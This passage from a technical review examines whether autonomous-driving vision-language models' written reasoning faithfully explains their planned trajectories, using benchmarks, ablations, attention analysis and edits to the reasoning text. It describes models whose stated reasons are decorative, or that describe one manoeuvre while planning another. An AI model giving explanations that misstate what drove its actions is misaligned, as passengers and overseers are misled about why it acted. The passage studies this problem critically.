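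The trajectories could have moved a lot despite that small rise, since a plan can change and still end up equally far from the recorded drive. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore also measured the distance between the plans with and without damage. With the seed fixed, this distance exceeded their threshold of 5 metres in 18.8% of cases under mild noise and in 70.6% under the heaviest. If their formula combines all 64 points of the trajectory, as it appears to, 5 metres corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.6 metres per point. Neither noise nor fog covers part of the image as the rectangle did, so the two studies don't test quite the same thing.

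## Checking whether the explanation names the right cause

Even an explanation without hallucinations can name the wrong cause. To catch that mistake, a tester has to know which of the visible objects affected the car's decision.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tried to establish what caused the driver's behaviour at 815 moments of recorded driving, then questioned 13 models about them. The recordings show human drivers, so the benchmark measures whether a model can identify what mattered to the driver. A model could answer every question correctly and still misreport the cause of its own trajectory. A low score is more informative, because a model that regularly attributes a driver's behaviour to irrelevant objects gives little reason to trust the causes it cites for its own behaviour.

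### Active, dormant and distractor objects

Suppose a car goes straight through an intersection on a green light. A pedestrian at the kerb is about to step onto the crosswalk, and a car is parked on the right shoulder. Chembu and colleagues call the light active because the driver is going ahead because of it. The pedestrian is dormant, since she isn't affecting the car yet but would if she stepped into the road. The parked car is a distractor, which is visible but has no realistic way of affecting the driver's actions.

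An object X is active if the driver would have behaved differently without it:

S(scene) ≠ S(scene without X)

S stands for the car's speed, acceleration and change of heading, and X is missing for the whole two seconds before the moment in question. The window matters because a cause can end before its effect does. For example, a green light that the car has just passed no longer constrains it, but is still the reason the car is in the intersection.

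An object is dormant if it fails this test but would pass after one physically possible change within half a second. The object has to make the change itself and already show some sign of doing so. A pedestrian facing the road and moving towards it counts as dormant, but one standing near the crosswalk with her back to the traffic does not. The parked car doesn't count either, even though its door could open.

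Removal is an awkward test for some causes. Many drivers would also cross an intersection that had no traffic lights, so a green light is better compared with a red one. The test is even harder to apply when a car has two sufficient reasons to stop, such as a pedestrian on the crosswalk and a stationary vehicle in front. Removing either one alone would leave the car stopped, so the formula counts neither as active. The labelling procedure has a special rule that keeps both, which is sensible but departs from the formula in the kind of scene where explanations are likely to name the wrong cause.

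### Association, intervention and counterfactual questions

The questions follow a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level requires information that the levels below it lack. In driving terms:

- Association: what is usually present when a car goes straight through this intersection?
- Intervention: if someone stepped off the far kerb now, would you have to brake?
- Counterfactual: you passed the parked truck without steering. Had it drifted half a lane towards you, could you still have done that?

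A model can answer an association question from patterns in recordings alone, since green lights and moving cars occur together. An intervention question is about the effect of a change. A counterfactual question starts from what the car did and changes one thing in the past, so the answer depends on how fast the car was going and how much room it had.

Chembu and colleagues moved questions down from the counterfactual level if general driving rules were enough to answer them. Their own introductory example, whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, would probably be moved down too.

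The answers also have to account for the consequences of a change. If a red light turns green, the vehicle waiting in front of the car also moves off, but a vehicle in the next lane that is responding to a different signal stays put. The benchmark adds a simpler level, called discovery, for questions such as which object is currently constraining the car. Many of the benchmark's association questions require the model to reject a false cause, such as a large truck on a parallel road.

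### Who decided what the cause was

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, which are graphs of what was influencing what at 3,189 moments in nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. It worked from camera images, overhead maps, and the positions and speeds of nearby road users. People reviewed every graph and corrected 46% of them. They demoted 1,739 objects to distractors and promoted only 314 distractors.

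Claude therefore tended to report causes that the reviewers did not, although Chembu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts may be part of the reason. The same tendency could bias automatic training labels such as Alpamayo's, most of which no person checked.

Language models then wrote 7,285 questions about 815 moments the researchers had selected for variety. About 47% concern distractors, 33% active objects and 20% dormant ones. Five in six are yes-or-no questions, and the rest are multiple-choice with four options.

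In a check of 365 questions, an annotator who couldn't see the official answers disagreed with three of them. Two annotators independently labelled 50 moments. Their agreement was 0.91 for distractors, 0.87 for active objects and 0.63 for dormant ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The lower agreement on dormant objects makes sense because people have to guess whether a pedestrian is about to move.

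These checks show that people agree with each other and with the labels, but not that the labels match the driver's reasons. As with BDD-X, nobody could ask the drivers. One automatic rule also reclassifies road users behind the car as distractors, so the benchmark will probably miss the reason when a driver stays in lane because someone is coming up fast from behind.

### What the models got right

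Random choice would give 45.8%. The three error columns give each model's ADE in metres, first for the recorded drive and then for scenes with a hypothetical change.

| Model | Correct answers | Recorded drive | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 70.6% | 1.79 | 3.46 | 4.91 |
| Impromptu VLA | 69.3% | 1.27 | 5.69 | 2.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 66.0% | 3.68 | 5.76 | 3.58 |
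| OpenREAD | 63.8% | 3.97 | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (general) | 62.9% | 7.71 | 4.81 | 4.18 |
| ORION | 57.3% | 8.10 | 7.88 | 4.73 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 54.9% | 0.68 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| RecogDrive | 54.3% | 1.19 | 4.30 | 1.97 |
| SafeAuto | 49.4% | 5.43 | 4.53 | 3.35 |
| WiseAD | 39.4% | 2.91 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 1.31 | 2.70 | 1.70 |
| SimLingo | 34.0% | 4.65 | 5.07 | 2.12 |
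| OmniDrive | 24.1% | 5.39 | 4.51 | 2.48 |

Four of the ten driving models score below chance, but this may partly reflect how their answers were scored. Chembu and colleagues counted any answer they couldn't parse as wrong. ORION got 0% on the multiple-choice questions, apparently because of its output format, but 68.7% on the yes-or-no questions.

A model that habitually answers yes would also score poorly on questions about whether removing a distractor would change the driving, because the right answer is always no. OmniDrive got 8.9% of these questions right.

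When a question gave a conspicuous but irrelevant object (a distractor) as the reason for the car's behaviour, UniDrive-VLA was right 15.4% of the time and Alpamayo 1.5 was right 16.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for Cosmos-Reason-2. On average, the driving models scored 6.8 percentage points higher on active objects than on distractors, while the general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower on active objects. Driving models seem inclined to accept prominent objects as causes. If they do the same when explaining their own driving, their explanations will often cite real objects that did not affect the manoeuvre.

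Training for driving may have contributed to this. Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with general-purpose models built on the same or a similar language backbone. OpenREAD scored 2.3 points below its counterpart, RecogDrive 8.7, UniDrive-VLA 11.2 and Alpamayo 1.5 33.7. The RecogDrive comparison is approximate because RecogDrive uses InternVL3 and its counterpart was InternVL-3.5.

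They suspect that differences in training rewards explain the spread. Alpamayo is rewarded for reasoning that fits the trajectory, whereas OpenREAD is also rewarded for correct answers to questions. That is plausible, but they compared only a handful of finished models and didn't retrain any with a different reward.

They also examined the internal values in the last ten layers of Alpamayo 1.5. On all but the counterfactual questions, these values varied along the equivalent of only 1.4 to 3.7 independent directions, compared with 43 to 58 for Cosmos-Reason-2. OpenREAD's last layers showed no such collapse. This is consistent with the idea that Alpamayo may have lost some of its ability to answer varied questions, but it doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

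### From the right cause to the right action

*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also known as AutoDriDM, tests whether knowing what matters in a scene helps general-purpose VLMs decide what to do. It shows each model a single front-camera image and asks which object most influences the driving decision and, in a separate question, which action is best. Experienced drivers wrote the reference answers.

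GPT-4.1 chose the right object 67.5% of the time and the right action 57.0% of the time. LLaVA's 72-billion-parameter version did better on actions (51.6%) than on objects (45.9%). For the two Qwen models that Tang and colleagues examined most closely, correlations between different tasks mostly fell between −0.2 and 0.2, so choosing the right object was a poor predictor of choosing the right action. Some correct answers also came with faulty reasoning.

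This is a reason not to infer one ability from the other, but it is limited evidence about driving explanations. The models didn't plan a trajectory, and the format allows only one most important object, even when a driver has two good reasons to slow down.

Chembu and colleagues told the model about a hypothetical change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked it for an answer and a new trajectory. There are 1,000 reference trajectories for comparison, 209 for interventions and 791 for counterfactuals. Recordings can't show what the driver would have done in these hypothetical cases, so a language-model agent created the references by choosing the car's positions while a program checked for collisions, lane position and feasible motion.

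The references are not the only reasonable paths. The program also limits changes in speed to 1.5 m/s per half-second, or 3 m/s². A car travelling at 10 m/s needs almost 17 metres to stop at that rate. If a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead, a model that brakes harder than that, as it should, will be penalised for departing from the reference.

#### The missing correlation

Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled", citing a correlation of −0.1 between correct answers and trajectory error. However, they measured that error on the recorded drive, without any hypothetical change. Their published averages for the hypothetical scenes give a correlation of about 0.3 for interventions and 0.7 for counterfactuals, so models that answered more questions correctly tended to plan worse paths in these scenes.

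With 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.5, and 0.7 with one from about 0.2 to 0.9. Three of the best answerers are general-purpose models without driving-specific training, and leaving them out lowers the counterfactual figure to about 0.5. The data therefore don't establish that causal understanding and planning are independent, much less that understanding makes planning worse.

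A more useful measure is how often the paths changed at all. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of hypothetical cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. WiseAD changed its path in the right direction 48.7% of the time, and the next best model, UniDrive-VLA, did so 20.1% of the time.

Chembu and colleagues also describe several models as swerving wildly, because their error was much larger in intervention scenes than on the recorded drive. The ratio of these two errors doesn't measure swerving, because it can rise even when a model's plan stays the same. Suppose the plan is 1 metre from the recorded drive on average, and the hypothetical change moves the reference by 4 metres. If the plan doesn't change, the error rises to between 3 and 5 metres. They list RecogDrive as a swerving model, with a ratio of 3.6, even though it hardly ever changed its path.

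In all of these tests, the camera images still showed the original scene. A model given a sentence about a pedestrian and an image of an empty crosswalk has conflicting information, and a model that ignores the sentence might still respond to a pedestrian in the image. Other researchers have avoided this conflict by removing objects from the images.

### Five false reasons in one scene

Chembu and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether the reasoning text affects the trajectory. They tested four models (Alpamayo 1.5, OpenREAD and two general-purpose VLMs) on one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five texts that called for different behaviour. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, another described the light turning red and the car braking immediately, and the other three called for accelerating,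 turning left and turning right.

They repeated this while masking the images, the car's past motion, or both, which prevents the network from retrieving information from those tokens. If the text matters, the five versions should produce five clearly different paths.

| Available besides the new text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 | General-purpose VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | No effect | No effect | No effect |
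| Images | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Past motion | Some effect | No effect | Unusable paths |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect | Unusable paths |

Chembu and colleagues infer that Alpamayo's trajectory component never reads the reasoning, and call the text "functionally decorative". OpenREAD provides better evidence for a similar conclusion. New text made no visible difference to its path when the images were available, but did change the path once the images were removed, so the text evidently could reach the part of the model that produces the trajectory.

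The Alpamayo result is much harder to interpret. The appendix states that the five texts replaced the model's own reasoning, but not where they went in the sequence or whether the model recomputed its cached keys and values afterward. Alpamayo's action expert gets the reasoning through this cache, so if the cache still held the old text, or no text, the expert couldn't have responded to the new text.

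It is unclear whether the action expert produced these trajectories. The prompts in the appendix are for waypoints written as structured text, with no other output. If the experiment used these prompts, it tested the language backbone's ability to write coordinates, and Alpamayo doesn't normally generate its trajectories this way.

Alpamayo's path didn't change when the text changed, even with the images and past motion masked. This could mean that the planner had learned to ignore the reasoning, or that the reasoning never reached it. To tell which, the researchers would have needed a control showing that the new text changed the information available to the planner.

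Another problem is that some of the texts contradict the images, most obviously when the text describes a red light and the camera shows a green one. The safe response is then to keep to the original path, and an engineer might prefer a model that does so. The result would be more informative in scenes where the images are ambiguous and the text could reasonably resolve the ambiguity.

Chembu and colleagues use this experiment to explain why hypothetical changes had so little effect on trajectories. They argue that the changes and the five texts enter through the same "reasoning channel", but their prompts show that the changes were part of the user's question, while the texts replaced the model's own reasoning. A model could therefore ignore one and use the other.

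### Cross-examining the model

A cheaper check is to keep asking questions. It doesn't require labelled causes, reference paths or access to the network. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, used this approach with Video-LLaMA2, a model that answers questions about video. They followed up with causal, contrastive and counterfactual questions about driving. At the crosswalk, these could be:

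- Causal: why did the car slow down?
- Contrastive: why did it slow down instead of changing lanes?
- Counterfactual: would it have slowed down if the pedestrian had not been there?

Suppose the model first answers that the car slowed for the pedestrian, and then that the car would have kept its speed without any pedestrian because the road was clear. If the images show a vehicle braking ahead, the second answer omits it. If the model instead answers that the car would have slowed anyway for the vehicle ahead, its first answer is at best incomplete. Both answers can still be true, because the pedestrian and the vehicle may each have been reason enough to slow.

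A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The model may have explained the braking correctly and then got the harder hypothetical question wrong.

Consistent answers don't prove faithfulness either, because a rationalisation can be consistent. Within one conversation, the model can build on its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for each question prevents this, but the model can still produce the same rationalisation each time from its general knowledge of driving.

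In *CausalDriveBench*, models scored better at giving reasoning that agreed with their own answers than at recognising the conditions under which a cause would matter. Two language-model judges rated the written reasoning from 0 to 2. Agreement with the answer had the highest average score, at 1.16. Recognising the causal conditions had the lowest, at 0.54, and every one of the 13 models scored lowest on it.

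Atakishiyev and colleagues caution that it is still unclear whether a language model's output is faithful to the reasoning it gives. Follow-up questions can't settle this for a driving system, but they can produce predictions that an intervention can test, such as that the car would have kept its speed without the pedestrian.

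## Training a planner with and without the reasoning text

To find out what a planner needs, researchers can run an ablation, in which they remove one kind of data. For example, they train one planner to write its reasoning before the trajectory and another on the same drives without the reasoning, then compare how well the two drive. They can withhold the images or the ego data in the same way.

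In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues concluded from a large set of ablations that reasoning text is a by-product of training that hardly affects the plan. Their planners drove equally well with and without the text, but the conclusion may not follow, because two planners can reach the same score in different ways.

### DriveMind and its planners

Song and colleagues built a dataset called DriveMind, with about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a public collection of human driving with detailed annotations. Much recorded driving is uneventful, so they sampled each of 61 scenario types in proportion to the square root of its frequency. A type 100 times as common as another contributes only 10 times as many samples.

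Each sample contains images from eight cameras at a single moment. The ego data come as text: the car's position and velocity now and over the past three seconds, and a point on the route ahead. The planner has to produce reasoning text and then the car's positions and velocities for the next three seconds.

GPT-4.1 wrote the reference reasoning with access to the driver's future path, but its instructions were to sound predictive and never mention the future. It also received object positions, lane layouts and traffic-light states from the annotations, so it could write the reasoning with little invention. Human reviewers checked whether about 5,000 of the texts fitted the images, made sense and agreed with the driver's path, and sent back two. However, a good rationalisation would also pass all three checks.

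Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, on different versions of this dataset. They tested the planners on 2,800 nuPlan scenarios. The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. A serious collision, leaving the road or making almost no progress gives zero, and otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, safety margin, rule compliance and comfort. These are the results at three seconds:

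| What the planner had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | FDE | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, images, ego data | 92.56 | 92.38 | 1.02 m | 2.15% |
| Images, ego data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 1.02 m | 2.55% |
| Ego data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.98 m | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, images, ego data without past motion | 82.82 | 87.93 | 2.08 m | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, images, route point only | 57.70 | 81.32 | 4.05 m | 5.27% |
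| Reasoning, images, no ego data | 54.56 | 79.19 | 4.60 m | 6.58% |
| The VLM before fine-tuning | 31.50 | 36.99 | 13.75 m | 9.87% |

The top three planners score within a quarter of a point of each other in closed loop, and one of them had no images. Removing the ego data lowered the score by 13 points. The planner trained with reasoning text is ahead only on collisions. If the collision ratio is a share of scenarios, the difference between 2.15% and 2.55% is about 11 scenarios out of 2,800, which could easily be chance.

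A second VLM, LLaVA-1.6, showed the same pattern, scoring 91.32 with everything and 92.87 with only the ego data. OmniDrive, which learned DriveMind's reasoning as separate tasks, scored 92.47 with ego data and 79.69 without. Training a planner in two stages, first to write the reasoning and then to plan from its own text, didn't help either (91.45).

### How a planner can drive without looking

The sample that Song and colleagues print in full shows how a planner without images can do so well. The car is moving forward at 3.71 m/s on a gentle left-hand curve. Over the past three seconds, its sideways velocity has changed from −1.27 to −0.10 m/s, with left as positive, which is an increase of 0.39 m/s each second. Suppose the car keeps its forward speed and its sideways velocity keeps increasing at that rate. After three more seconds, it will be at

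forward: 3 × 3.71 = 11.1 m

left: 3 × (−0.10) + ½ × 0.39 × 3² = 1.5 m

The human driver ended up 9.8 metres forward and 1.9 metres to the left. This calculation, which uses no information about the road, misses that point by 1.4 metres. The trained planners miss by about a metre on average.

Extrapolating a car's speed works because cars usually keep doing what they are doing. But a planner that learns to do this keeps its speed when the scene changes, and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which accompanies an open driving model, calls this the inertia or copycat problem.

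The shortcut also works when the car is already responding to something. When the car is waiting for a pedestrian to cross, for example, the planner only has to predict that a stationary car will stay stationary. In nuPlan scenarios of this kind, the planner with only ego data scored 95.06, against 95.27 for the planner with all inputs.

Even so, a lost shortcut explains only part of the large drop without ego data. Every planner needs to know the car's speed, and images from a single moment don't show it. KE:SAI makes the same point about its own model's input. A human given one photograph of an empty road couldn't place the car three seconds later either, because it might travel 15 metres or 45. Past motion is easier to call a shortcut, and removing it alone caused 4.5 points of the 13-point drop.

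### What equal scores can't show

The ablation by Song and colleagues supports the claim that, on this test, a planner can learn to do without the reasoning. It doesn't establish their broader conclusion that planning and reasoning are disconnected. Each row of the table is a different network that adapted in training to the inputs it received. The planner trained with reasoning may therefore compute its trajectory from the text and still score no better than one that learned to extrapolate without it.

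The test also leaves little room for reasoning to help. A planner without images scored 92.54, so most of the available points don't depend on anything in the scene. If scores stay this high without camera images, they are unlikely to show the effect of removing text that describes those images. The other road users in the simulation follow the recording and don't react to the planner. Scores are given at one, two and three seconds, which suggests that the runs are very short and leave little time for a late reaction to cause a collision. Song and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to the weakness of current benchmarks.

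Every fine-tuned Qwen planner without ego data had the reasoning text, so the results don't show whether the text helps when the planner can't use ego data as a shortcut. Testing this would require a planner with images but neither ego data nor reasoning. If that planner scored 79, the text would make no difference there either. A score of 70 would mean that the text adds nine points and that the ego data had hidden this benefit.

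A later revision of the paper adds some tests on a single trained planner. When Song and colleagues replaced the images with those from a contradictory scene, the closed-loop score went from 92.38 to 92.27. This is much better evidence that the planner makes little use of images, because the network stays the same. Oddly, cropping the correct images and adding noise lowered the score further, to 90.79, so the images have some effect. Replacing the decision in the reasoning text gave a score of 92.17. Several other groups have run this kind of intervention in more detail.

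### Rewarding better plans

Song and colleagues next tried to strengthen the link with reinforcement learning. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which a model produces several outputs for the same input and training favours those that score above the group's average. With R as the reward of one output, its advantage is

A = (R − average R of the group) / (standard deviation of R in the group)

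The group size was eight. For the planner that already had reasoning, 90% of the reward depended on how closely its positions and velocities matched the human driver's, and 10% on whether the answer followed the required format.

This planner's closed-loop score fell slightly, from 92.38 to 91.74. When GRPO started from the VLM without fine-tuning, the score rose from 36.99 to 84.51 with ego data, but to only 55.44 without. Song and colleagues write that the planner trained without ego data fell well below the original VLM. Its open-loop score and collision results were well below the VLM's, but its closed-loop score was 18 points higher.

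They take the results as evidence that even reinforcement learning can't connect reasoning to planning, but the reward didn't specifically encourage that connection. The model received the same reward for a trajectory whether it reached it by reasoning or by extrapolating the car's motion, and the format reward depended only on the layout of the text, regardless of its content.

In a further run, they rewarded the planners when their text mentioned the traffic lights, signs and nearby road users that matter for the decision. The planners learned to mention more than 70% of them and remained about as sensitive to errors in the ego data as before. A model can get this reward for describing a pedestrian without using the description to plan.

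### Falsifying the car's motion

To measure that sensitivity, Song and colleagues added a small sideways velocity to the ego data and left the images alone. If the car's speed is v and the added velocity is a fraction δ of it, a planner that took the false number at face value for T seconds would end up δ · v · T metres to the side. They compared the actual shift with this distance:

relative shift = (distance between the two end points) / (δ · v · T)

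For example, a car at 10 m/s with δ = 0.1 appears to drift sideways at 1 m/s. Over three seconds that would take it 3 metres off course, which corresponds to a relative shift of 1. They ran the GRPO-trained planner with reasoning on 300 scenarios:

| Added velocity, as a share of speed | 2% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift of the end point | 0.55 m | 2.17 m | 3.75 m | 5.89 m | 15.46 m |
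| Relative shift | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.04 | 2.17 | 2.04 |

A relative shift of 1 might be excusable, because speed sensors are normally reliable and a single set of images can't show sideways drift, though it does show the lane the car should stay in. A relative shift of 2 is not excusable, because the planner moves the car twice as far as the false velocity would carry it. GPT-4o, which had no driving-specific training in this study, had a relative shift of 1.35 at δ = 0.1.

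This probe shows that the planner depends heavily on ego data, but it doesn't test the reasoning text directly, and a planner could depend heavily on both.

In the other probe, Song and colleagues kept the car's current state but mirrored its past path, so a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but the text still gave correct reasons for the original one, so a passenger would read reasons for turning left while the car planned to turn right. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected, but they don't say how many they inspected.

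This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the text and the ego data indicate opposite directions and the trajectory follows the ego data. However, the mirrored input is physically unrealistic, since the past path no longer leads into the current velocity, and nothing like it occurs in training. The result therefore shows only that the planner follows the ego data when the two conflict. The text may still influence the trajectory in ordinary driving, when it agrees with the ego data.

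### Where the attention goes

Song and colleagues also looked inside the GRPO-trained planner. As a language model generates each token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it draws from each. For every source of information, they calculated

share = (attention from trajectory tokens to that source) / (attention from trajectory tokens to all sources)

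The last row below is what remains after subtracting the other three from 100%.

| Source | Early layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | 17.11% | 21.12% | 19.37% |
| Ego data | 11.52% | 17.93% | 26.97% |
| Images | 2.47% | 2.51% | 1.82% |
| Other text | 68.90% | 58.44% | 51.84% |

The paper concludes that reasoning and planning are "almost entirely disconnected", but its attention figures don't seem to support this. The reasoning text receives about a fifth of the attention in the final layer and more than the ego data in the early and middle layers. However, these shares are summed over tokens, and the reasoning in the printed sample is several times as long as the ego data, so each word of reasoning receives less attention than each word of ego data. More than half of the attention goes to other text, which the paper doesn't break down.

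A large attention weight doesn't show that the content affected the output, as with the image regions in Kim and colleagues' controller. A small weight on the word "stop" can also have a large effect.

The images can also affect the plan indirectly, through the reasoning text. The planner directs 11.52% of its final-layer attention to the images while it writes its reasoning. If it then computes the trajectory from that text, the trajectory tokens need to attend very little to the images. Their 1.82% share of attention to the images is therefore what one would expect from a planner that reasons as its designers hoped. The results with swapped images and mirrored history are evidence against that interpretation, but the attention weights are not.

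### Planners that improve with reasoning

Other developers report better planning with reasoning. Hwang, Xu and colleagues trained EMMA, Waymo's text-based planner, to generate its reasoning before the trajectory. On Waymo's internal data, it planned 6.7% more accurately than the same kind of model trained to output only the trajectory. The gain came from identifying critical objects and stating a general decision. Describing the scene made no difference to planning, though a passenger might find that description the most informative part.

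NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo again improves on a trajectory-only model, by up to 12% on challenging cases, with minADE falling from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. This metric counts only the best of several trajectories the model proposes for a scene. A model that writes a different reason each time may propose more varied trajectories, such as one that yields and one that goes ahead, and that variety alone makes it more likely that one of them is close to the recording. A lower minADE doesn't show that the model would have chosen the best trajectory.

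The results may not conflict with those of Song and colleagues. NVIDIA selected difficult cases, and Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead instead of three, which gives extrapolation more time to go wrong. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because in the hardest nuPlan scenarios the planner without images still matched the one with everything, at 88.84 to 88.56.

These gains also come from comparing separately trained networks, so they have the same weakness as the DriveMind ablation. There are at least three ways in which reasoning could have improved the driving:

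- The planner uses the content of the text. It has written "pedestrian about to cross", and this makes it slow down.
- Learning to write about pedestrians makes the network better at detecting them. The driving would then improve even if an engineer switched the text off.
- Generating 40 extra tokens gives the network more computation before it commits to a trajectory, and other words might have done as well.

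Only the first makes the text part of the reason for the manoeuvre. Developers could separate them by training a model with reasoning text and then running it without that text, or by having it generate irrelevant text of the same length.

NVIDIA's summary of *Alpamayo 1* presents better decisions and "interpretable reasoning" as parts of one achievement, but either claim can be true without the other. Training on reasons may improve a planner even if its decisions don't depend on the reasons it writes. A planner's decisions may also depend on its text without being any better, because the text only puts into words what the ego data already implied. Equal scores with and without reasoning, as in DriveMind, are compatible with this second case, so they are much stronger evidence against the claim that reasoning improves driving than against the claim that it explains driving.

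### A small planner without language

Competitive driving may not require reasoning text. In November 2026, KE:SAI released a planner with 68 million parameters, about 150 times fewer than Alpamayo 1 or 1.5, and reported that it outperformed both in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator. The planner has no language model and gives no reasons for its decisions. Its inputs are the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. Training took less than a day on one machine with eight GPUs.

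Much of KE:SAI's method is meant to prevent shortcuts. The network first learns to recognise roads and objects without knowing the car's speed. It then receives the speed and learns to plan, and it gets the route points only in the final stage. Even then, training drops each of the three points 91% of the time, so about three-quarters of the examples have none (0.91³ ≈ 0.75) and the planner has to work from the scene. In KE:SAI's experiments, this order worked better than giving the planner the route points from the start with the same amount of computation.

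According to its developers, the planner beat two well-known reasoning models in simulation without writing any text. This doesn't show that Alpamayo would drive as well without its text, because the systems also differ in size, training data and design, and KE:SAI's training data include about seven hours of scenes made for AlpaSim. The developers also name only the older Alpamayo models in the comparison, not the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super.

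A planner that produces no reasoning text can't replace one that does for someone who wants explanations, however well it drives. But if it drives well, it weakens the argument that a car needs to reason in words to do so, which developers often use to justify the extra computation of generating text.

### A planner that treats the reason as optional

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, could be used to compare planning with and without reasoning text in one network. A 4-billion-parameter VLM processes the images, the ego data and, if available, a written reason. A separate planner then generates the trajectory from the VLM's stored keys and values, much as in Alpamayo. Of the 2.83 million examples used to train the planner, 24.2% include a reason and the rest leave it blank.

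Because this planner has been trained both with and without a reason, an experimenter can test it on the same scene both ways without giving it an unfamiliar kind of input. Any difference in its plans then comes from the text, not from a separate training run. The VLM stays frozen while the planner trains, so this training can't change how the VLM represents the scene or the text it generates. If the planner does better with the reason, the test still doesn't show whether the reason's content mattered or whether any text would have helped.

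A later reinforcement learning stage also uses the text. For each scene, the VLM writes eight reasons, the planner generates a trajectory after each, and training favours the trajectories with the highest rewards. This encourages the planner to use any reasons that improve its plans, and equally to ignore any that make them worse.

The reasoning texts have a hindsight problem, because a larger Qwen model wrote them for training after receiving a summary of the manoeuvre the driver went on to make. Other models then checked the texts and rejected those that revealed what happened next.

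*Qwen-Drive-1.0* also tests the finished model's reasons on NVIDIA's public recordings. A judge model extracted the key object and the driving decision from each text. The object was right in 65.33% of cases, the decision in 55.59%, and both in 41.26%. The best of the other models got both right in 5.73% of cases, but the other models hadn't trained on texts made for this format. The Qwen team cautions against reading Alpamayo 1.5's 3.44% as a sign of weak causal reasoning.

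By these figures, 14.33% of the texts had the right decision but the wrong object, which is about a quarter of all the correct decisions. A planner that followed one of those texts would do the right thing and its score would improve, even though the passenger would get the wrong reason.

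## Editing the reasoning text of a trained model

Editing the reasoning text of a single trained model avoids having to compare separately trained networks. An experimenter replaces the model's written reason before the model computes a trajectory, then measures how much the trajectory changes.

The method comes from research on language models. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or planted a mistake in it, then checked whether the final answer changed. Driving researchers also have to decide how much change matters, because a trajectory can move by any amount, while a multiple-choice answer either changes or doesn't.

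Two teams ran such experiments in 2026. Manalu and colleagues edited the text of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on recorded drives. A team at Uber edited the text of the same models, except AutoVLA, in the CARLA simulator as part of the *VLADriveBench* evaluation. The teams largely agree about ORION, but Manalu and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text weakly coupled to its driving, while the Uber team calls that text "strongly causal".

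### Replacing a reason

Suppose a model approaches the crosswalk and writes "Slowing for a pedestrian on the crosswalk." The experiment then has four steps:

1. Save the text and fix the random seed, so that chance can't move the plan between runs.
2. Insert the model's own text again through the editing software and compute the trajectory. It should match the original.
3. Insert a paraphrase, to see how much the plan moves when only the wording changes.
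4. Insert text with a different meaning, meaningless filler or nothing at all, and measure how far the plan moves from the one in step 2.

Manalu and colleagues used five edits besides the paraphrase. In the crosswalk example, they could look like this:

| Edit | Text that the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Reducing speed because someone is on the crosswalk." |
| Reversed decision, written by a language model | "Speeding up because the crosswalk is empty." |
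| Negated decision, from a fixed template | "The path ahead is clear, so there is no need to slow down." |
| Decision from another scene | "Moving left to pass a parked truck." |
| Filler | Full stops and line breaks, as long as the original |
| Deletion | Nothing |

A planner that uses the meaning of its text should respond more to the reversed, negated and borrowed decisions than to the paraphrase. Filler and deletion instead test whether the planner needs any text at all.

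Step 2 is especially important for the Alpamayo models because new words have no effect unless the experimenter also updates the backbone's stored keys and values. The Uber team rebuilt them by passing each inserted text through the backbone token by token. With the model's own text, the rebuilt keys and values were identical to the originals in all 11 logged runs, and the trajectories matched exactly in 22 runs. ORION's trajectories moved by less than 2 millimetres, probably because of rounding on the graphics processor.

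### Subtracting the effect of a paraphrase

For each scene and seed, Manalu and colleagues measured the distance d between the plan after an edit and the plan after the model's own text. They then subtracted the distance for the paraphrase:

Δ(edit) = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

For example, if reversing a decision moves the plan by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, Δ is 0.6 metres. A Δ near zero means the edit moved the plan about as far as the paraphrase did.

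The subtraction can understate an effect because it ignores the direction in which each edit moves the plan. If the paraphrase moves the plan 0.5 metres to the left and the reversed decision moves it 0.5 metres to the right, Δ is zero even though the two plans are a metre apart. In general, the two plans are at least Δ apart.

To put these distances on a scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked the cameras and measured how far each model's plan moved. For Alpamayo 1.5, a reversed decision gave an average Δ of 0.639 metres, and blanking the cameras moved the plan by 3.28 metres:

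0.639 / 3.28 ≈ 0.19

Reversing the stated decision therefore had about 19% of the effect of removing all the images.

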